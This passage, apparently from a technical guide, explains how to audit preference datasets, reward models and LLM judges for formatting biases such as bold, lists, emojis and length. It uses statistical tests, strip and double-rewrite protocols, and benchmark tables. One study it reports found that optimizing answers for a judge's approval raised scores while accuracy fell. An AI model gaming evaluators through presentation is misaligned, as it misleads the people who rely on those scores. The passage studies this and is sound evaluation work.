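Bold appears in 10.2% of chosen responses and 8.8% of rejected ones. The difference is small because only 700 pairs are discordant, meaning that exactly one of the two responses uses bold. In those pairs, the response with bold was chosen 420 times, or 60%. The log-odds are $\ln(420/280)$, or 0.41, which is the weight that the one-feature reward model in the previous section would learn. With ideal tuning at $\beta = 0.1$, that weight would multiply the odds of bold text by about 58.

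McNemar's test checks whether such a split could be luck. If bold had no connection with the label, each discordant pair would be like the toss of a fair coin. With $b$ pairs in which only the chosen response has the feature and $c$ in which only the rejected response has it, the test statistic is

$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(420-280)^2}{700} = 28.$$

Chance alone gives a value above 3.84 about one time in twenty, and a value of 28 or more about once in eight million. The 95% confidence interval for the win rate is 56% to 64%.

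The win rate matters more than the test statistic, because a large enough dataset makes any imbalance significant. With 70,000 discordant pairs, a win rate of 50.5% would be statistically significant but corresponds to a weight of only 0.02. Small datasets, on the other hand, can miss real imbalances. An auditor needs about 200 discordant pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 60%, and about 780 for a true win rate of 55%. If only 1% of pairs are discordant for emojis, getting 780 discordant pairs requires about 78,000 pairs in total, so finding no significant imbalance in a smaller dataset is weak evidence that emojis are harmless.

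The coin-toss calculation also assumes that the pairs are independent, and they often aren't. Four answers to one prompt can form six pairs, and one heavily bolded answer will appear in three of them. The usual remedy is to compute the confidence interval by resampling whole prompts instead of single pairs. An auditor who tests many features also needs a correction for multiple tests, since twenty harmless features will produce about one false alarm at the 5% level. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a common choice, limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged features.

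### Adjusting for length and authorship

Suppose that in the invented dataset the answer with bold was the longer one in 500 of the 700 discordant pairs. It won 345 of those (69%), but only 75 of the 200 in which it was shorter (37.5%). Averaging the log-odds of the two groups cancels the advantage of being longer and leaves 0.14 for bold, a win rate of about 54%. Most of the apparent preference for bold was therefore a preference for longer answers, and the confidence interval for the adjusted win rate includes 50%.

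A logistic regression does the same with exact word counts. For two answers A and B in random order,

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(w\,\Delta f + v\,\Delta \ell),$$

where $\Delta f$ is 1 if only A has the feature, −1 if only B has it and 0 otherwise, and $\Delta\ell$ is A's word count minus B's. The weight $w$ is the feature's log-odds between answers of equal length. The auditor should count words after removing the markup, or the asterisks and tags may themselves count as length. This adjustment can remove too much. If writing a list leads a model to cover more points, and raters like the extra points, then some of what the regression attributes to length began with the list. It is safest to report $w$ with and without the length term.

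The cleanest way to control for authorship is to compare pairs in which one model wrote both answers. Suppose the invented dataset has 250 such discordant pairs, and the answer with bold won 130 of them (52%) but 290 of the other 450 (64%). Raters then probably favored the models that use bold more than they favored bold itself, although 250 pairs are too few to rule out a modest preference for bold. If every pair has two different authors, the regression can include a rating for each model, so that the estimated effect of bold reflects only wins beyond what the models' records predict. Both methods require the dataset to record which model wrote each answer.

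Preference data can be unsafe to train on even when the adjusted win rate is near 50%, because a reward model can still learn the raw correlation between bold text and the preference label. The unadjusted win rate is a better indicator of that risk.

### Counts from widely used datasets

Zhang and colleagues ran similar detectors over several public collections. The table gives the share of chosen and of rejected responses with each feature. Users of LMSYS's Chatbot Arena cast the arena votes, and GPT-4 labeled the other two collections.

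| | Arena votes, chosen / rejected | AlpacaEval, chosen / rejected | UltraFeedback, chosen / rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 49,865 | 169,927 | 61,135 |
| Bold | 7.61% / 4.54% | 42.76% / 16.78% | 3.15% / 2.62% |
| List | 38.84% / 31.67% | 61.73% / 49.96% | 34.52% / 27.88% |
| Emoji | 0.73% / 0.62% | 1.99% / 1.40% | 1.08% / 1.00% |
| Link | 1.20% / 1.08% | 1.58% / 1.32% | 3.17% / 2.32% |
| Exclamation mark | 18.52% / 15.77% | 23.34% / 21.84% | 22.50% / 23.96% |
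| Average words | 192 / 160 | 325 / 239 | 198 / 175 |

These figures are shares of all responses, not counts of discordant pairs, but they set a minimum for the discordant win rate. When chosen responses have a feature more often than rejected ones, the win rate is lowest if the two answers in a pair share the feature as rarely as possible. For bold in the arena votes, that minimum is 7.61 / (7.61 + 4.54), or about 63%. The minimum for bold is about 72% in AlpacaEval and 55% in UltraFeedback. For lists, it is between 55% and 57% in all three datasets.

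Zhang and colleagues conclude that people and GPT-4 both prefer bold text and lists, and that GPT-4's preference is usually stronger. The evidence for this difference is weaker than the AlpacaEval column alone would indicate. In AlpacaEval, a model whose answers are better than the reference model's and also use more bold will widen the gap even if bold has no effect on the judgments. In UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 also labeled, the gap for bold is smaller than in the human votes. The team suggests that grading four separate qualities, such as truthfulness, reduced the effect of format on GPT-4's ratings. But the gap for lists is about as large in UltraFeedback as in the arena, so this can't be the whole explanation.

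The team also reports that people don't share GPT-4's preference for emojis and links. But in the arena votes, chosen responses had slightly more of both than rejected ones, and the relative gap for emojis was larger than in UltraFeedback. A difference of 0.11 percentage points is about 55 pairs out of nearly 50,000, so these counts are a poor basis for any firm contrast between people and GPT-4.

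A fourth collection, with 700,000 pairs, merges many open datasets, including UltraFeedback. The emoji pattern is reversed there, with emojis in 0.49% of chosen responses and 0.61% of rejected ones. An audit of a merged dataset should therefore repeat the count for each source. In all four collections, chosen responses were also longer on average, by 13% to 36%. None of these counts adjusts for length or authorship.

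### When the author determines the label

Some developers do without raters and always treat a larger model's answer as chosen and a smaller model's as rejected, as in the Tülu experiment in the previous section. Author and label then coincide in every pair, and no adjustment can separate them. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, worked out what this means for formatting. Take someone who guesses the chosen response from one feature alone, picking the answer that has it and tossing a coin when both or neither do. If the larger model uses the feature in a share $p_c$ of its answers and the smaller one in a share $p_r$, and one guesses in the better direction, the accuracy is

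$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r\rvert.$$

If the chosen responses all come from a model that uses bold in 80% of its answers, and the rejected ones from a model that uses it in 30%, picking the response with bold, and guessing when both or neither have it, identifies the chosen response 75% of the time. Adding prompts doesn't help, because the two models still use bold at different rates.

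The overall gap can also hide larger gaps within particular kinds of prompt. Suppose that the larger model uses bold in 80% of its mathematical answers and 30% of its letters, while the smaller model uses it in 30% and 80%. With equal numbers of each kind of prompt, the overall gap is zero, yet anyone who can tell the two kinds apart can use bold to identify the chosen response 75% of the time. A language model can certainly tell them apart, so the auditor should measure the gap separately for mathematics, code, advice and so on.

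The formula is arithmetic, so it holds for any set of pairs, including those with many authors. Given the counts above, bold alone would predict the label correctly 63% of the time in AlpacaEval and 51.5% of the time in the arena votes.

Curci and colleagues kept the prompts of an existing preference dataset and had pairs of models write new answers. In the original dataset, which used many models and an LLM judge, the chosen response was longer in 55% of pairs. This rose to 82% when Qwen3-4B wrote the chosen responses and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected ones, and to 87% with two Gemma 2 models. Two pairings of OLMo 2 models were nearly balanced, at 48% and 44%.

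Style features other than length also predicted which responses were chosen. The team used a logistic regression to distinguish chosen from rejected answers to GSM8K's math problems, based on eleven such features, including bold text, bullets, numbered lists and a row of hash signs before the final answer. For an OLMo 2 pairing with little length imbalance, the regression scored a random chosen response above a random rejected one 83% of the time. For a second pairing, selected to show how bad the problem can get, the figure was 100%, so style alone was enough to predict every label. These figures cover only math problems, where models have distinctive ways of marking the final answer, and the separation may be weaker elsewhere.

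During DPO on such pairs, models learned to rank the chosen response first about 27 percentage points more often than on the original dataset, but they improved less on benchmarks. OLMo2-1B-SFT gained an average of 4.8 points across four benchmarks from the original data, but lost 0.1 points when averaged over five fixed pairings. Drawing the answers from nine models without adding a judge helped three of the four models tested. Gemma2-2B-it, for instance, gained 2.0 points instead of 0.8, which was still less than the 3.8 it gained from the original data.

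This pattern fits a model that learns to recognize the author by style, but Curci and colleagues didn't remove the style features and retrain, so they haven't shown that style caused the poor results. Geng and colleagues gained six points from pairs written by two Qwen models, so fixed pairings can work, but an auditor can't assume that a given one will. A style-only classifier is a quick way to measure how well style predicts the label.

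### Finding features nobody listed

Detectors find only what the auditor thought to look for, and few people would have thought to look for goblins. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-step method for searching a preference dataset without listing the targets in advance.

1. An embedding model turns each answer into a vector of numbers that represents its content and style. Subtracting one answer's vector from the other's gives a vector for how the two differ. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild these difference vectors from a small set of features. The team used 32 features per dataset, of which about four are active in a typical pair.
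2. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes what separates the two answers, for example "uses emojis". Another model then applies that description to 300 other pairs. If its verdicts don't correlate with the feature's actual values, the team discards the feature.
3. A logistic regression estimates how well each remaining feature predicts the label, with the difference in word count as a control.

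The first two steps don't use the labels, so an auditor can run them before paying for annotation. They show which preferences a dataset can measure.

The team applied the method to seven datasets, after removing prompts with objectively correct answers, such as math and code. In arena data, Markdown-style formatting with headings, lists and bold text appeared as a feature in 45% of pairs. At equal length, the predicted win rate was 19 percentage points higher for the more formatted answer than for the less formatted one. If the effect is symmetrical, the more formatted answer wins about 60% of the time. Much of the arena's preference for formatting therefore remains after controlling for length. However, the regression doesn't control for which model wrote each answer, so some of the remaining preference could be due to stronger models using heavier formatting.

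Structured formatting won in most of the datasets. In Community Alignment, a set in which one model wrote four deliberately different answers to each prompt, paragraphs in place of bullet points lowered the win rate by 48%, even though individual annotators disagreed about this more than about anything else. Tone was less consistent. Movva and colleagues had a language model mark the same features in 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets, and found several whose effect changed sign:

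| Feature | Raises the win rate in | Lowers it in |
|---|---|---|
| A flippant joke instead of advice | Reddit, arena | HH-RLHF |
| An informal tone | Arena | PRISM |
| A critical stance that stresses harms | Reddit | Community Alignment |

PRISM is a collection of conversations in which people discussed values and contested topics with 21 language models. The detailed description of the informal tone includes jokes, exclamations and emojis, so a developer who merges arena data with PRISM may be combining opposite preferences about emojis. The conflict over refusals is more serious. HH-RLHF annotators preferred answers that deflected unethical requests, but in the arena data refusing lowered the win rate by 31%, the largest effect in that dataset.

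These features capture much of what is predictable about the labels. They predicted the labels with an average score of 0.67, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.77 for a reward model that the team trained on the full text. The features are also broad. The arena feature combines headings, lists and bold, and with only 32 features, a rare link or stray HTML tag is unlikely to get its own. The method is best for deciding which detectors to write. Counting discordant pairs then gives a separate figure for each feature.

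A second approach has a language model write the detectors. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, gave a model batches of unlabeled examples and asked it to propose surface patterns, each with a one-line program to detect it. A second model checked the programs against their output and sent faulty ones back for repair. On a dataset of sentence pairs about logical inference, 301 of 395 candidates passed, so about a quarter were unusable even after repair. The pipeline then tested each pattern against the labels on one part of the data, corrected for multiple tests, and kept only those whose results replicated on another part.

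Ravuru and Srivastava ran the search on RewardBench 2, a set of chosen and rejected responses for testing reward models, with six subsets. The results varied sharply:

- In the Focus subset, nine of the ten strongest features concerned things other than particular words. Most were length and formatting, and they marked the *rejected* response.
- In Factuality, Markdown headers helped to predict the label.
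- In Math, an opening in a teacher's tone predicted the chosen response.
- In Safety, apologetic refusals had an odds ratio of 161, and every response with such a refusal had the same label.
- In Precise IF, which tests exact instruction-following, none of the 95 candidate patterns was significant.

A reward model biased toward formatting would lose points on Focus, while one biased against formatting would score well without assessing relevance. On Safety, however, the feature with the largest odds ratio is probably part of what the subset is meant to test, because declining a dangerous request is often the right answer. Someone has to read the pairs, since no statistic can be used to distinguish such a feature from an artifact.

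A model also won't necessarily use an association that exists in the data. Ravuru and Srivastava trained two classifiers on the inference data and edited out the ten strongest patterns one after another. One classifier relied on nine of them and the other on six. The pattern with the highest odds ratio, about 10, had no clear effect on either, although that test had only 27 edited examples.

### Planting a known artifact

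If an audit finds nothing, the data may be clean or the audit may be too weak. One way to tell is to plant an artifact and see whether the audit finds it. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, did this for a collection of 2.8 million texts with real-world verdicts such as upvotes, prizes and acceptances. They appended a footnote mark to 55% of positively labeled jokes and 15% of negatively labeled ones. In another test, they resampled the jokes so that a joke's time period predicted its label. Their audit caught every planted artifact.

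The audit combines three checks. The first tests whether anything besides the writing predicts the verdict, for instance by scrambling the text to see whether a model can still predict the verdict. The second looks for features that predict the verdict only because they correlate with something else. If horror prompts attract both more first-person stories and more upvotes, first-person narration will seem popular until the auditor compares stories within a genre. In the third, a language model judges, yes or no, whether a feature reflects how an item was selected or presented rather than how good it is.

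The planted footnote mark was a strong signal, however. In random pairs of one positive and one negative joke where only one had the mark, it would be the positive joke 87% of the time. An audit that catches this might still miss the 60% imbalance in the invented example. An auditor can test for that by planting marks at several strengths, down to the weakest imbalance that would matter for training, and reporting the level at which the audit begins to miss them.

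Spangher and colleagues treated confirmed artifacts in one of three ways. If a feature appeared in more than 60% of the data, they compared only texts with the same level of it. They deleted surface features that were easy to remove with a program, such as bot notices, signatures and web addresses. For the rest, they subtracted the part of the model's score that the artifacts could predict. They point out that each step changes the question, since a model trained on texts without links can no longer learn whether people value links. Deleting every web address also assumes that links have nothing to do with quality, an assumption that a later section examines.

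### What the pairs leave out

All the checks so far concern features that differ within the pairs. A dataset can pass them and still produce a poor reward model if its answers are unlike the ones the model will have to score. Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023) encountered this problem in *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, when they used 905,000 Stack Exchange questions to train a small model to score answers with more upvotes above answers with fewer.

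The votes were informative, since human annotators preferred the top-voted answer to the worst one 79% of the time. But the model trained on votes alone gave ChatGPT's answers low scores, although annotators preferred them to the top-voted human answers by 57% to 43%. It also scored language-model answers that drew on relevant sources below human answers to a different question. On 500 difficult research questions, it agreed with human judges on only 38.3% of pairs, below the 50% expected from guessing. People preferred GPT-4's answers to ChatGPT's in 94% of comparisons, but the model agreed with the human majority only 28% of the time.

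Rosset and colleagues attribute the low agreement to noise in the votes, the different style of language-model answers, and the lack of off-topic answers in the training pairs. Both answers in a Stack Exchange pair normally address the question, so training on these pairs wouldn't have taught the model to prefer on-topic answers. Agreement below 50% suggests that some feature systematically led the model to prefer the worse answer. We can't tell from the experiment whether that feature was formatting, length or something else.

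The team first tried adding answers to related questions as rejected responses. They picked these in proportion to their upvotes, so that the off-topic answers would resemble good ones in length, style and use of web addresses, and could be distinguished only by their content. The model became much better at ranking human answers when off-topic ones were mixed in, but its agreement with the judges on language-model answers fell to 34.2%. Adding pairs in which ChatGPT wrote both answers, one with sources and one without, raised that agreement to 56.5%. Adding three more kinds of constructed pairs raised it to 66.8%, slightly above GPT-4's 65.4%.

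An auditor should also run the detectors on a sample of answers from the model the developers plan to tune. Llama-3-8B-it, for example, uses bold far more often than people do on Stack Overflow. A reward model trained only on Stack Overflow pairs would often score combinations of markup, length and tone that those pairs rarely contained.

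## Testing whether a reward model or judge favors formatting

Counts of features in the training pairs show only what a preference model could have learned. For example, the open chat model Zephyr-Beta was tuned with DPO on UltraFeedback, where bold text, lists, emojis and links were all more common in chosen responses than in rejected ones, and exclamation marks were slightly less common. A DPO-tuned model can also score answers, using the log-ratio formula from the first section. When Zhang and colleagues tested Zephyr-Beta this way, it usually scored answers higher without bold text or emojis, had no preference about lists, and favored exclamation marks. It also mildly preferred links, which was the only result that matched the counts.

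Comparing a model's average scores for answers with and without a feature can also mislead. If a reward model scores answers with lists 2 points higher on average, it may favor lists, or those answers may be more thorough. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) point out in *RATE* that this comparison can show a large effect even if the reward model ignores the feature completely, and that more data doesn't fix this.

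What an auditor wants to know is how the score would change if the feature changed and everything else stayed the same:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y_{\text{with}}) - r(x, y_{\text{without}})\big].$$

Natural data contains only one of these two answers, so the auditor has to make the other. The test's reliability depends on how well that second version is made.

### Stripping the feature from a natural answer

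The simplest method is to remove the formatting feature from an answer that has it. A short program can remove asterisks, and a language model can handle more complicated markup. A reward model then scores the two versions separately. An LLM judge normally compares them side by side, so the auditor should present each pair in both orders in case the judge favors whichever answer comes first.

Stripping the formatting from an answer can damage the text. Bold and emojis can usually be removed without harm, but a list without its line breaks and numbers may become a string of fragments after a sentence that ends in "as follows:". A model that prefers the original may just be responding to this damage. Deleting a link can also remove a web address that the reader needed, so the two versions differ in content. The auditor should read a sample of the stripped answers and check whether a competent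 writer could have written them.

A strip test also covers only answers that already contain the feature, and writers tend to use lists where lists work well. Removing the list from a recipe doesn't show the effect of adding one to a condolence letter. Reber and colleagues warn that the effect of removing a feature where it occurs can differ substantially from the effect of adding it where it doesn't. An auditor concerned about lists spreading to unsuitable prompts needs to test additions too.

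### Rewriting twice

Adding a list generally means having a language model rewrite the answer, and the model may change other things too. In an example pair from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, a sentence about the benefits of exercise becomes a numbered list, but "improved mood" also becomes "Mood elevation". Rewriters also tend to correct spelling and smooth out clumsy sentences. If the auditor compares the original with the rewrite, the score difference will reflect these edits as well as the list.

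The RATE protocol deals with this by comparing two rewrites and ignoring the original. For an answer that has a list, it works like this:

1. A language model rewrites the answer without the list, with instructions to change nothing else.
2. The language model rewrites the result again, putting the list back.
3. The reward model scores both rewrites, and the auditor subtracts the score of the version without the list from the score of the version with it.

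If an answer has no list, the first rewrite adds one and the second removes it. Both versions have been through the rewriter, so any polish it always applies should cancel out when the two are compared.

Reber and colleagues checked this on a feature that shouldn't matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and corrected the typos without being asked, which raised the score to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. A second rewrite restored the vowel but not the typos and also scored −5.6, so the double-rewrite estimate is zero. Across the dataset, the single-rewrite estimate became less accurate as the team added more typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. Rewriting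 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

The team proved that the errors cancel on average under two conditions. The rewriter's unintended changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must not depend on whether the answer has the feature. Rewriting the formatting can easily violate the first condition. A rewriter that turns prose into a list may drop the words that connect one point to the next, and one that turns a list into prose has to add them. These changes go in opposite directions, so they don't cancel. An auditor who considers terse, disconnected points part of being a list wouldn't count these changes as errors. Rewriting twice also replaces the natural answers with the rewriter's own prose, which a reward model might treat differently from the answers it will score in training.

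The choice of method can change the conclusion. When Reber and colleagues applied RATE to several leading reward models, they estimated a much smaller effect of length than the difference in average scores between long and short responses had implied. They suggest that some of what people call length bias comes from confounded comparisons.

### A strip test of seven preference models

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues ran the most detailed early strip test. They took prompts from arena conversations, collected answers from seven chat models, and selected 200 answers for each feature. They then removed the feature from each answer and measured how often a preference model favored the original, counting ties as half a win. The percentages below have margins of error of up to about 7 points.

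| Preference model | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, prompted as a judge | 89.5% | 75.75% | 86.75% | 80.5% | 87.25% |
| Skywork-Critic, trained as a judge | 99.25% | 88.75% | 97.25% | 77.75% | 75% |
| Pairwise-model, trained to compare two answers | 97% | 93.5% | 70.5% | 64.25% | 84.75% |
| FsfairX, a standard reward model | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% | 28.5% | 64.5% |
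| OffsetBias, a retrained version of FsfairX | 77.5% | 84% | 28% | 38% | 62% |
| ArmoRM, which combines scores for several qualities | 98% | 50.5% | 55% | 34.5% | 27% |
| Zephyr-Beta, scored by DPO log-ratio | 37.5% | 50% | 26.5% | 72% | 58% |

GPT-4 Turbo favored every feature, choosing the version with bold text 89.5% of the time and the version with a link 87.25% of the time. The models that score one answer at a time varied far more. ArmoRM almost always scored bold text higher, showed no preference on lists, and favored answers without links. Many combinations of model and feature showed no bias toward formatting, so an auditor has to test the specific model and feature in question.

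FsfairX is a second example of a reward model for which the training counts are a poor guide to the strength of a preference. It was trained on the merged collection of 700,000 pairs, in which emojis were slightly less common in chosen responses than in rejected ones. Its preference went in the same direction but was strong, since it favored the version with emojis in only 15% of pairs.

Correcting some biases in a reward model can make another worse. OffsetBias retrained FsfairX on data meant to remove several biases, though not formatting biases. The model's preference for bold fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, but its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%.

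A result near 50% is ambiguous when ties count as half a win. A judge that always declares a tie gets 50%, and so does one that favors the list in half the pairs and the plain version in the other half. The second judge has strong preferences that cancel out, possibly because it favors lists for recipes but not for stories. An auditor should report wins, losses and ties separately for each type of prompt.

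### When formatting reversed a judgment of content

Zhang and colleagues also published two cases in which formatting changed which of two different answers GPT-4 preferred. The first question was how long a shadow a 60-meter building casts when the sun is 22° above the horizon. Both answers correctly gave about 148.5 meters. GPT-4 preferred the one with more formal mathematics, but switched to the other when the researchers added bold text to it. The second question was what the last word spoken at the end of the world would be, and who would say it. GPT-4 preferred an answer that drew on religion, literature and philosophy to one that imagined a few scenarios, but switched to the one with scenarios when it had bold text and a list.

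The two cases show that formatting can decide a close comparison. In neither case did a wrong answer beat a right one, and the cases don't show how often such reversals happen, because the researchers presented them as examples and not as a sample. The Bradley-Terry model also predicts that formatting can decide close comparisons. If one answer's content gives it a 60% chance of winning, it leads by about 0.41 points. A bonus of 0.64 points for a list in the other answer would lower that chance to 44%. With a lead of 3 points, the same bonus would lower it only from 95% to 91%.

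The size of the bonus therefore matters as much as the win rate. Reber and colleagues report standardized effects, which divide the average score difference between the versions by the spread of the scores. An auditor can do something similar by comparing the formatting bonus with the typical score gap between two natural answers to the same prompt.

Researchers can also look for the formatting bonus inside the model. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of features that people can often name, so anyone can see how much each feature contributes.

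### Comparing the model with people

A strip test can show that a model prefers lists, but not whether it prefers them too much. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* addresses this by asking people to judge the same matched pairs. It reports two figures for each of five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, flattery and vagueness.

- *Skew* is the share of matched pairs in which the preference model favors the version with more of the feature. The same calculation for human verdicts gives the human skew.
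- *Miscalibration* is the share of pairs in which the model's verdict differs from the majority verdict of the human judges.

A model can have the same skew as a group of people and still be miscalibrated. If the model and the group each prefer the list in half the pairs, but never in the same pairs, the miscalibration is 100%.

The researchers used 100 queries per feature. For structure, these were single-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o wrote the answers and rewrote them following the RATE protocol. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers then tested four reward models and three LLM judges.

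The reward models preferred the more structured version 89.5% of the time, but people preferred it about as often. Structure had the lowest miscalibration of the five features, at about 15%, while for jargon and vagueness the reward models disagreed with people in more than half the pairs. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* concludes that preference models rely too much on superficial features, but its results for the reward models don't support that conclusion for structure. Retraining the reward models to disfavor structure slightly increased their disagreement with people (see the section on corrections).

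However, the low miscalibration is weaker evidence of good judgment than it seems. If people prefer structure in 89.5% of pairs, a program that always picks the structured version will disagree with them in only 10.5%, less often than the reward models did. If a model and the human majority each chose structure 89.5% of the time, but independently of each other, they would disagree in about 19% of pairs. With 100 queries, the reward models' 15% isn't clearly different from that. The reward models matched people's overall rate of choosing structure, but there is little evidence that they could identify which answers benefited from it.

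The study has two other limitations. The researchers told the human judges to pay close attention to both content and formatting, which may have made formatting influence them more than it does in ordinary reading. The published prompt for removing structure is identical to the one for removing flattery. This is probably a copying error, but if the researchers used that prompt, the "unstructured" versions may have kept much of their structure. Anyone who reuses the protocol should check the released pairs first.

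*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* also looked for the origin of these preferences in 2,500 pairs sampled from the data used to train all four reward models. When only one answer in a pair was a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. The worked example in the section on how habits form uses this figure.

The 65.5% in the data and the 89.5% in the reward models measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that the reward models amplified the preference. The first figure comes from natural pairs, where the answers also differ in accuracy, detail and tone, so the list often loses for other reasons. The second comes from matched pairs, where almost nothing else differs. A reward model that had learned a bonus of exactly 0.64 for lists, the weight that fits a 65.5% win rate, would favor the list in every perfectly matched pair. People also preferred structure much more strongly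 in the matched pairs than in the training sample, so this kind of increase can occur without any training.

### Tests that hold correctness fixed

Correctness is sometimes a better standard than human preference. If one answer is right and the other wrong, the right one should score higher whatever it looks like. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), whose Easy, Normal and Hard scores the first section introduced, tests this with 1,327 prompts about general knowledge, mathematics, code and safety. In most cases, GPT-4o wrote both the correct and the incorrect answers, so that a reward model couldn't simply recognize the better author. GPT-4o then removed the Markdown to make the detailed plain versions, and summarized those to make the short ones.

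When Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models in 2024, the one with the best overall average scored 46.6% on Hard, where the incorrect answer is longer or more formatted. Its Hard score in mathematics was 28.4%, so it usually preferred the wrong answer. Scores have since risen sharply for some models. The 2025 rows below come from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), and the 2026 row is the ordinary reward model that Wang and colleagues trained as a baseline.

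| Reward model | Year | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 2024 | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 2025 | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 2025 | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 2025 | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 2025 | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |
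| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary training | 2026 | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |

The best model in the table loses only about 4 points between Easy and Hard, so reward models can largely ignore style when one answer is wrong. But newer models aren't always better. Wang and colleagues' 2026 baseline, trained on the same preference collection as the reward models in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, did slightly worse on Hard than the best overall model of 2024. The underlying language model also matters. *One Bias After Another* (2026) notes that the models in the Skywork-Reward-V2 series share a training pipeline, yet the version built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 16 points higher on Hard than the one built on Qwen3 8B.

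A high Hard score can also come from the opposite bias, a preference for short, plain answers. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct apparently had this bias, since it scored 69.4% on Hard but only 57.5% on Easy, where the correct answer is the longer or more formatted one. An unbiased model should have a small gap between Easy and Hard, and a good one should also score well on Normal.

RM-Bench measures the effect of Markdown less precisely than the effect of style in general. Only one of the three Hard comparisons, detailed plain text against detailed text with Markdown, comes close to isolating the markup. The other two also compare a short answer with a long one. Even in the closest comparison, the answers differ in more than markup. Correct answers to the safety prompts averaged 385 tokens with Markdown and 172 without it. Deleting markup alone could hardly halve an answer's length, so GPT-4o must have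 cut content as well. An auditor interested in Markdown should look at that one comparison separately and leave out the safety prompts.

Some evidence suggests that the test predicts what happens after tuning. Liu and colleagues compared four reward models trained on different datasets, and the language models tuned with them. The reward models with higher Hard scores on chat prompts produced language models whose ratings fell less when a benchmark adjusted for length and Markdown. Four reward models are too few to establish how close the relationship is.

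LLM judges can also reward presentation when correctness hasn't improved. In *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning*, Alazraki, Tan and colleagues (2025) optimized answers for a judge's approval. The judge's scores rose, but accuracy on math and reasoning fell from 45.9% to 44.2%, and average human ratings barely changed, from 6.22 to 6.24 out of 10. They suspect that clearer paragraphs and explanatory headers raised the judge's scores. They didn't test this by removing the headers and scoring the answers again, so other changes in the wording may have contributed.

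### Tests of judges from 2026

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared Markdown with plain prose using 50 pairs, each with the same content in both formats. The judges could declare a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for Markdown minus the share for plain prose, so 0 means no overall preference and 1 means the judge always chose Markdown.

| Judge | Bias toward Markdown |
|---|---|
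| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 |

A score of +0.76 means that 88% of verdicts favored Markdown, if there are no ties. The preference for whichever answer came first was at most 0.04, so judges with little position bias could still strongly prefer formatting.

To find out whether Markdown was easier to read, Soumik had two people judge 30 of the pairs. They preferred Markdown 57% of the time on average. On the same pairs, GPT-4o preferred it 53% of the time and the other four judges between 73% and 97%. Soumik concludes that the judges' preference is a bias rather than a response to better readability. That is convincing for the judges near 97%, but with only 30 pairs, the true human rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 75%, a range that includes the 73% of the lowest of those four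 judges.

The human results also differ greatly from those in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, where people preferred the more structured response in roughly nine pairs out of ten. The prompts, people and instructions were different. The comparison was different too, because a "more structured" response may be better organized as well as having more markup. No single human rate can serve as the standard for every audit, so the auditor needs human verdicts on the same pairs that the model judged.

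The judges in Soumik's test date from 2024 and 2025. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested newer judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, for nine biases. These judges hardly ever changed their verdict when the two answers swapped places. The tests included padding, emotional tone and fake citations but not Markdown, so they don't show whether the newer judges still favor it.

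The study also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed verdict without writing text. They cost far less to run than LLM judges, so they may become common in preference labeling. Some were very sensitive to style. When the better answer had an emotional tone, a typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. Most other changes mainly flipped verdicts the model had been unsure of, much as formatting did in Zhang and colleagues' two examples.

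Lukassen and colleagues correct for a judge's inconsistency, which would improve any formatting test. An LLM judge may change its verdict when it sees the same prompt again, especially if the answers are nearly identical. The researchers therefore sent each original prompt twice and subtracted the share of verdicts that changed on repetition from the share that changed with the added feature. If removing bold text changes 12% of verdicts and repetition alone changes 9%, the effect of the bold text is 3 percentage points. They call a judge biased only if the 95% confidence interval for this difference lies entirely above 5 percentage points.

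The other is to add the feature to the better answer in some tests and to the worse answer in others. A judge that favors bold text will make errors when the worse answer has it, while a judge that penalizes bold text will make errors when the better answer has it. A test that adds bold only to worse answers would miss the second judge's bias.

Passing one test doesn't rule out other biases. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored 86.5% on RM-Bench's Hard comparisons but was highly susceptible to several of the twelve biases in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026).

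### When 50% is the right target

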